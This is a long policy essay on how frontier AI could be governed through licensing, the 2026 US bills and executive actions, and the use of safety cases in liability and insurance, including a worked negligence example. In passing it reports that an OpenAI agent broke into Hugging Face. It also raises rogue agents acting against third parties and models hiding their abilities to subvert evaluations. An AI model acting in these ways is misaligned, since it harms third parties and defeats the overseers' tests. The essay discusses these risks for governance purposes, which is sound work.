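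Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps one attacker can harm millions who have never used it. A successful trial with a few thousand willing users could reveal almost nothing about this risk. Several companies also share responsibility for an AI product, since one may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it to hospitals. The developer's licence would not control what the others did.

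These objections mostly concern what officials can learn from tests, and are weaker against the idea of requiring permission. Nuclear licensing may be a better comparison, because a reactor operator also has to argue about accidents that have never happened at its plant. But nuclear regulators understand reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so the uncertainty remains. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better evaluation methods, which is consistent with the plan to introduce compulsory reports before enforcement powers.

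A company must apply to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and it can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A government could apply the same rule to internal use of a frontier model. The developer would submit an early safety case, and officials would have a limited time to block that use. This would cover the period between training and release without requiring approval for every experiment. But because developers could proceed unless officials objected, an agency with too few staff would let weak cases through.

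Strictly enforced licence conditions would prohibit open-weight releases above the threshold. A regulator can normally withdraw a licence when its holder stops meeting the conditions, and the developer of a model that anyone can download could not meet conditions such as monitoring the model's users.

Soon after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, Jeremy Howard, a researcher and advocate of open AI, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access to the most capable models would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had access, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. His objection is strongest for models whose misuse would cause limited and reversible harm. It is weaker if a model could help an amateur cause mass deaths, because punishing the user afterwards would not undo the harm.

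A regulator could reduce the conflict by licensing access in stages. The developer could first offer the model through an API, then apply a year later to publish it, with evidence of how people had tried to misuse it. By then defenders might have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. Outside researchers would still have to wait for the access they need to study the model independently, which would be a loss for supporters of open models.

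### Approval in Washington without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government began to influence the release of frontier models without adopting any of these schemes. According to the blogger stephenvantran (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the administration was studying an order that would let developers release models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

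The executive order that followed in June was formally much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give officials access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The government helps choose those partners. The order expressly states that it creates no compulsory licence or clearance before release.

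An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier*. The post argues that the order was voluntary in name only, because no sensible company with a frontier model would refuse to take part. Two episodes that summer gave this view some support.

On 12 June the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

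The administration does not formally require all developers to obtain approval before release. The order against Anthropic was compulsory but applied only to that company, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Still, a developer planning a launch would be unwise to ignore what happened to Fable 5. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now functions as a licensing authority, deciding what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. The White House has refused to publish its framework.

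This arrangement lacks most of what the 2023 and 2024 proposals would have provided. A developer that wrote an excellent safety case would not know which risk threshold it had to meet, and outsiders could not check whether officials had read the case or had treated two companies equally.

Opponents of licensing see the events of 2026 as a warning. A government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government disliked, a danger it considers especially great because people use AI to produce speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites China, where it says light registration and safety reviews gradually became a licensing regime that also controls what models may output.

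This is a more immediate worry than companies capturing the regulator. The best reply is that the administration gained this leverage without a licensing statute. A law with published criteria, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal could give developers more protection than they have now. It would also give officials a permanent power that a later government might abuse, and safety is a flexible enough standard that officials could use it to hide other motives. An independent commission, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, would give the president less direct control over decisions, though presidents can try to control commissions too.

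Since September the administration has emphasised company controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits, and at first it had no deadlines.

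The White House published commitments by AI companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

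The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor in December, release a model in January and receive the audit in the summer. Under a licence, by contrast, the company would have to wait for the reviewer to finish before releasing the model.

### The bills of 2026

Congress has discussed stronger measures since the summer. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). That month, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

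Two days after that report appeared, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for enforceable government standards and compulsory independent evaluation, and asked that states keep the right to go further. It did not ask for a licence or a safety case. The coalition was broad, and its members may have found it easier to agree on who should write the rules than on what developers should have to prove.

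By early December there were three main bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest to the licences proposed in 2023 and 2024. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A statute could also limit that practice, since officials would have to follow the procedure Congress wrote.

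The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government testers inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, regulate development. CAISI could make companies state limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow, and then keep to those limits. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers could achieve some of the aims of people who wanted training licences in 2024, without requiring the regulator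 to predict whether each planned model would be safe.

One weakness is that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers might have trained several new generations of models. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. In the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described these powers as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. During the waiting period, officials could therefore stop an obvious threat but would have much less power over a model whose safety was merely doubtful.

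The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The original July version would have licensed the evaluators instead of the models. It directed a Commerce official to license and oversee independent verification organisations and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

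Licensing the evaluators is a sensible precaution even in a scheme that also licenses models. Developers who pay for their own evaluations can choose the quickest and least critical evaluator, and a regulator that can remove careless evaluators has some influence over the whole market. But even a competent evaluator cannot say whether a model passes unless someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Without federal standards, the evaluator or the developer could end up making that decision.

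The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy, who said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This places some burden of proof on developers but leaves open what they would have to submit. In the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, evaluators provide the main evidence under all three bills, and the developer's own argument has no clear role. A regulator could give it a role by requiring a safety case along with the test results, which would give evaluators specific claims to challenge.

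### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the bill, evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves and would not have to meet any federal standard. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and explain in detail why the model posed a risk.

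Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would not have to give special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

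Suppose a reviewer concludes that the hacking exercises in the imaginary safety case were too easy. Under a scheme like MONITOR's, the model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so the developer would have a strong reason to run better tests. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove that the model was dangerous. The flawed exercises would show only that the developer's evidence was weak, and the lack of information about the model would make it harder to stop, so the department might well lose.

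OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint falls between these positions. It would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the strength of such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. A developer would have little reason to help the evaluators finish early if a delay would not hold up its release.

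| Proposal | Who examines the model | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The model stays unreleased unless the government approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The release can go ahead if the model meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The release can go ahead unless the government blocks it |
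| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | The developer can release the model unless a court stops it |

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a court involved: four months earlier, the administration had forced it to withdraw a model with little warning. The blogger thezvi, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. A judge who can demand evidence helps protect against a government that wants to punish a critic.

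Congress could provide that protection without moving the burden of proof. The regulator could refuse a licence in writing, and the developer could ask a court whether the refusal was reasonable and fair. The court would check for retaliation or carelessness but would not have to decide afresh whether the model was safe. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a post about the Center for AI Policy's model bill, suggested a similar division, in which approval would rest on technical grounds and judges would ensure that the process was fair. However, appeals take time, and if a company wins after a year, its model may no longer be worth releasing.

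Anthropic's draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could therefore have strengthened the rules.

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

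## Safety cases as evidence of reasonable care after harm

A safety case can matter even where nobody had the power to stop a model's release. If the model later harms someone, a regulator or court can use the safety case to decide whether the developer was careless. The developer still writes it before launch, but the regulator or court may not read it until years later. If the argument is weak, the company then loses money rather than a licence.

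The explicit proposal for this role consists of two sentences by Buhl and colleagues in 2024. They suggested that governments could combine safety cases with liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, and that a regulator could later use a case to judge whether a developer had been negligent in deploying a model. They did not mention courts or explain how a judge would use the document. Lawyers writing about AI liability at the time covered much of what is missing, though they mostly discussed testing and safety practices in general.

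### What a victim has to prove

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The details vary between American states, but a plaintiff usually has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose an attacker without technical training uses the imaginary trillion-parameter model to shut down a power grid, a hospital patient dies in the blackout, and the patient's family sues the developer.

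Duty means the developer was legally required to take care not to harm people like the patient. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury usually has this duty, even towards strangers. The developer would reply that the attacker created the risk, and courts in different states might rule differently on that. A shop that only lost sales during the blackout would have a weaker claim, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

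Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. The safety case bears most directly on this point.

To prove causation, the family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had been careful. This is hard if the attacker could have got the same help from another company's model. The family must also show that the death was a foreseeable kind of result. The safety case could help them do this if its list of scenarios includes an untrained person attacking critical infrastructure, because the developer would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

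Damage means harm that the law recognises, so a near miss usually gives nobody a claim. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only data reported stolen at that point were answers to a hacking benchmark. A licensing authority could refuse a licence because of such an incident, but a court awarding compensation would mainly ask what the loss was worth.

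The family has to prove that each of these points is more likely true than not, so if nobody can tell whether the hacking exercises were hard enough, a court would probably find for the developer.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution's cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*.

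Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare the cost with the reduction in expected harm. If *P*₀ is the probability without the precaution and *P*₁ the probability with it, omitting the precaution is careless when:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Suppose management refused the reviewer's request for two more months to build better scaffolding and rerun the cyber tests, and launched on time. The figures below are invented and cover the first year of use.

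| Quantity | Example | What the safety case would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rerun (*B*) | $12 million | Little; the figure comes from the company's accounts, though review notes may record the expected delay |
| Probability of a grid attack without the rerun (*P*₀) | 0.1% | Test scores, attacker scenarios and the developer's reasons for trusting them |
| Probability with the rerun and any safeguards it led to (*P*₁) | 0.02% | Evidence about how well those safeguards work |
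| Loss (*L*) | $20 billion | The type and scale of harm considered, but not usually its price |

The $20 billion loss consists of 1,000 deaths, valued at $13 million each, and $7 billion of other damage. American agencies use a similar value per death when they assess safety rules. The rerun would have reduced the expected loss by 0.08% of $20 billion, or $16 million. That is more than it would have cost, so skipping it was careless. If both probabilities were half as large, the benefit would be $8 million and skipping the rerun would be reasonable.

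The result would change if the model met the numerical objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing such an event. The expected loss would then be $2,000, and no court would expect the developer to spend $12 million to reduce it. The rerun would justify that expense only if it lowered the probability by at least 6 in 10,000, which is 6,000 times the entire risk the developer claims. The family's lawyers would therefore attack the evidence for the developer's figure first.

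Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Jurors usually decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the formula mainly helps lawyers organise their arguments. The decision depends on what the developer knew or should have known at the time, and a safety case is useful partly because it is a dated record of this.

However, people find it difficult to ignore how things turned out. In an experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, 24% of participants who had to decide in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among participants who learned that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not paying. A dated safety case cannot remove this bias, but it gives the developer better evidence than its employees' recollections.

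### SB 1047 in California

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, came closest to giving safety documents a formal role in deciding whether a developer had been careful, though it did not mention safety cases. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

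Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections that, if carried out, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

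The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. The bill listed four considerations as relevant, but not conclusive, in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
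- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

The protocol described procedures, so it resembled a safety framework more than a safety case. But a developer would have needed something like a safety case to do well on the last consideration. In the grid example, the attorney general could have asked why the company chose easy hacking exercises and whether competitors had used harder ones. The comparison with competitors would have given each developer a reason to match the most careful of them. Because the comparison was not conclusive, a developer could not have defended itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

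The maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm was 10% of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million of training computation, the first penalty could not have exceeded $10 million, less than the cost of the rerun in the example. The stronger deterrents would have been damages, which the attorney general could also request, and ordinary lawsuits by victims, which the bill still allowed.

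An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Legislators replaced this with "reasonable care" in August 2024, after objections from companies including Anthropic. The original wording was closer to a safety case because it concerned how confident the developer could be about the outcome. Under the later wording, a developer would be judged on whether it had behaved sensibly, which it could do and still produce a dangerous model.

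Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection had little to do with using safety documents as evidence. Even so, SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no general duty of reasonable care.

### Industry practice as a standard

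Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare, that courts would consider a developer's safety practices even without a special law. Tort law already applied to AI developers, they wrote, and industry practice and safety standards could influence what courts regarded as reasonable care. They saw lawsuits as a complement to regulation.

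Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reached a similar view in a 2024 primer for RAND, a research organisation. They warned that developers who fail to adopt leading practices, such as rigorous testing and red-teaming, could greatly increase their exposure to liability. By the same reasoning, if most frontier developers wrote safety cases, a company without one would have to explain why to a jury.

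Following industry custom is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs in the trade carried radios, but Hand wrote that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a safety case that lacked substance by showing that its competitors' cases were just as weak.

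The most careful company can also raise the standard of care expected of others. Lawyers suing another developer could already cite Anthropic's published Risk Reports to show what a company can analyse and disclose before an accident. Lawyers suing Anthropic could cite them too, if its later reports were less thorough.

### Strict liability, where care is no defence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought that negligence law would require too little of developers. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2024, he argued that courts tend to ask whether a developer omitted a known precaution. Since nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, a developer could take every precaution a court would recognise, still cause a disaster, and not have to pay for the harm.

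Weil proposed strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In the grid example, a careful developer that reran the tests would still leave a 0.02% chance of a $20 billion loss, or $4 million of expected harm. It could ignore that harm under negligence law, because it had not been careless, but under strict liability it would have to include the $4 million when deciding whether the release was worthwhile.

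The developer would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of. Launching without rerunning the tests would carry an expected liability of $20 million, while the rerun and the remaining risk would together cost $16 million. Rerunning the tests would therefore save the developer an expected $4 million, even if no outsider could have discovered that it had skipped them.

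These incentives weaken if the company cannot pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Weil proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. He also proposed allowing punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller accidents that revealed a risk of something much worse. To calculate those damages, a court would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, so it would face the same uncertain probabilities as a regulator applying a risk threshold.

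A judge might not accept that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Courts ask whether an activity remains highly risky even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is in common use. Millions of people use chatbots every day, though few companies train the models behind them. The safety case could influence this decision. A developer would oppose strict liability by citing any convincing argument in it that the model could not cause serious harm, and a victim would cite any admission that the remaining risk was large and that nobody knew how to reduce it.

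The idea gained support in 2026. Porcaro argued after the OpenAI attacks that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that courts should therefore treat it as ultrahazardous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that Tsalidis (2026) drafted and the Future of Life Institute published in July, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering an injury, and developers could not use contracts to make other companies pay on their behalf. Victims could still sue for negligence.

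A companion bill would make safety documents more important. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model, and courts deciding whether the model was defective would consider its human control mechanisms, the developer's safety protocols and how rigorously the model was tested. The bill's findings state that developers have almost exclusive access to the evaluation results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Victims would need access to these documents, so it matters how willing developers are to write things down.

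### When candour becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually force the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, through a process called discovery. This could give the family's experts more information than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports at the company's invitation. The family's lawyers would also have a strong incentive to find flaws, so the trial would automatically produce a rival risk case.

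The family would look first for the reviewer's note asking for two more months of testing. It would show that the company knew about a weakness, that someone had proposed a remedy, and how long the remedy would have taken. A developer that never reviewed its safety case would have no such note. It could still be liable for failing to review it, but the family would have to prove what a proper review would have found.

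Research on other products suggests that jurors punish companies for reasoning explicitly about risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to impose larger punitive damages on a car company that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it, even when the company had placed a higher value on human life. A lawyer who knew these results might advise an AI developer not to put a probability of mass death in writing.

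The developer could respond by writing defensively. Its staff might discuss their worst doubts only in person, use vague wording that nobody can later prove wrong, and have lawyers edit the final text. The safety case would then be less useful to the executives who decide whether to launch. OpenAI's written dissents would be especially exposed, since each is an employee's best argument that a training run is too dangerous.

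A written objection with a good written answer is strong evidence of care, so a company that plans to take objections seriously has less to fear from recording them. But some objections have no good answer before launch, and a safety case is most valuable when it reveals them. Strict liability would make recording them less risky, because a victim who does not have to prove carelessness gains less from an embarrassing document. The document could still matter for punitive damages.

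Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so it is unlikely to keep a safety case out of court if the developer wrote it mainly to decide whether to launch a product. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers arranged for a security company to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the company's report to the people suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

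Some lawyers have argued for a separate privilege for candid self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a shipping company's routine safety meetings. The court said that companies already have good reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

Full privilege would also prevent a safety case from serving as evidence of care, because a developer cannot show the jury the favourable parts while keeping the rest secret. A narrower rule seems more promising. Federal law protects some analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations but leaves ordinary medical records open to discovery. Legislators could similarly protect reviewers' comments and dissents while keeping the finished safety case and the test results available to victims. The family could not use the note that would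 help it most, but reviewers would be more likely to write such notes when executives needed them.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure

A safe harbour goes further than privilege by protecting a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Kolt and colleagues proposed one in 2024 for developers' reports to government. Later bills offered protection from liability for harm caused by the AI system itself.

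Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. According to VentureBeat, it was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose information about their models' training and specifications. It dealt mainly with mistakes by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, so it had little bearing on catastrophes.

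Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The protection would cover events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, as well as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

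The grid attack would easily qualify. Skipping the rerun was careless under the Hand formula, but recklessness is more serious and usually means knowingly ignoring a grave risk. A developer that had published its reports could therefore owe the patient's family nothing. The family's best hope would be to find a written warning that management had ignored, which gives the developer another reason to avoid putting warnings in writing.

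PPC Land reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic took a very different position. The lawyer Elena Gurevich criticised the bill for reducing liability to "compliance rituals". Her criticism is fair if publishing a report is enough to qualify for protection, because a developer with a poor safety argument could then receive the same protection as one with an excellent argument. The audit law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 was a separate bill.

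California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a safe harbour based on outside review. The original bill would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature had not passed it by the end of that year. Certification could reward good safety cases more reliably than publication does. But the certifiers, like the independent evaluators in the 2026 bills, would need an agreed level of acceptable risk and a reason not to be lenient.

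As a compromise, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims showed that it had misled the certifier or ignored new information. In the grid example, the developer would lose the presumption if it had told the certifier that its reviewers were satisfied. This would give developers a reason to be candid with the certifier while still allowing victims to sue.

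In its assessment of OpenAI's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, was the backstop for the other obligations but also the hardest part to define. Liability matters particularly in a scheme like OpenAI's, in which the government's evaluators cannot block a release.

### Insurance

An insurer could read the safety case before anyone suffered harm and, unlike a court, would have money at stake from the start. In the example, the rerun reduces expected liability by $16 million. If the developer were fully insured and the insurer passed on that saving as a lower premium, the $12 million rerun would pay for itself immediately.

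Insurance also gives a company a reason to disclose weaknesses that it would prefer not to mention elsewhere, because the insurer may be able to refuse to pay if the company concealed an important risk when it applied for cover. However, opposing lawyers might later obtain the documents the company gave the insurer.

Catastrophic AI risk is hard to insure because insurers set prices mainly from past claims, and there have been few AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer could limit its payout to, for example, $500 million, but it would then have little reason to study the difference between a $1 billion accident and a $20 billion one. American nuclear law deals with this by requiring operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents, and it caps their total liability. A similar fund for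 AI would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety cases, but a liability cap would leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

### Liability in the bills of 2025 and 2026

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain safety documents by letting European courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents. A separate directive on defective products covers software and allows courts to order disclosure. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

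In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says the bill would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and argues that it would hold back American AI. A March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and the companies that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A safety case would be useful evidence under either bill, though neither summary mentions one.

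The Senate negotiations of September 2026 followed the same approach. Stan reported that companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. At the end of that month, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would make candour even riskier, because an employee might fear prison for signing a safety case that turned out to be wrong.

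The White House also favoured lawsuits over new rules, but experts doubted that existing American law covered harm by rogue AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A company whose servers an agent attacks has usually never been the developer's customer, so it cannot rely on a contract and may struggle to prove that the developer was careless. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, proposed in October, would make it easier for such third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

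The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, addresses the same gap as part of a wider system of federal oversight. Hashim and colleagues, who call its liability provisions ambitious, say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. When the sponsors announced the bill in November, they emphasized civil penalties, which go to the government rather than to the people harmed.

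The value of a safety case under this provision depends on whether a developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. If it could not, a victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would only have to prove that the model caused the damage and that the developer did not intend it. A safety case would help the developer prevent such attacks and obtain insurance, but would not free it from liability if one occurred.

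The grid attack would probably fall outside the provision, because a person planned it and the model did what that person asked. The patient's family would still have to prove negligence, and the quality of the cyber tests would be central to the trial. A developer could therefore face strict liability when its model acts on its own and a negligence claim when the same model helps a criminal, and its safety case would be decisive evidence only in the negligence claim.

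## Whether to require safety cases before the science of evaluation was ready

Requiring safety cases works only if someone can tell a good one from a bad one. In 2024 even people who favoured safety cases doubted that anyone could do this reliably for advanced systems. Some concluded that governments should wait for better methods before making laws that depend on safety cases. Others thought that a developer who could not show its system was safe should not release it, and that the developer was responsible for solving the lack of good methods.

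### What evaluators could not do in 2024

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), thought in August 2024 that capability evaluations were enough for the models of the time, which could not cause certain severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Practice on these models would only partly prepare developers for much more advanced ones, and AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for those.

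AISI gave several reasons. Every method for reducing the risk from very capable systems depended on unanswered scientific questions. A case would also need many kinds of evidence, including a serious but failed search for signs of danger. And researchers disagreed about basic questions:

- whether capable models will try to subvert the safety methods that people apply to them
- whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves, for example by having AI systems debate each other
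- whether mathematical proofs of safety can work for frontier models
- whether AI progress will level off before severe risks arise
- how formal the structure of a safety case should be

People could settle the last question by trying different formats. The disagreement about subversion is more serious because it affects what a test result means. A reviewer who thinks a model might hide its abilities will not be reassured by a low score, and repeating the test will not help. AISI responded with its programme of sketches and did not propose making safety cases compulsory.

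Seven months earlier, Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) had raised a narrower concern about the quality of evaluations. Apollo feared that companies would go to court over evaluations that stopped a profitable release, and thought existing evaluations could not yet withstand a legal challenge.

Its main example was how much a model's score depends on the wording of the test. One study it cites found that small changes in prompt format could change the accuracy of widely used open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5 points. The model in the imaginary cyber case scored only a little below the apprentice, so a change of that size might decide whether it had crossed the red line.

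Capability evaluations also have to measure the most a model can do, and better prompting keeps raising that level. In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with a new prompting technique. GPT-4 still did better when both models used an older one. Days later, Microsoft used another technique to narrowly beat the new record with GPT-4. A low score therefore shows that one technique failed to draw out a capability, and the reviewer has to guess whether another would have worked.

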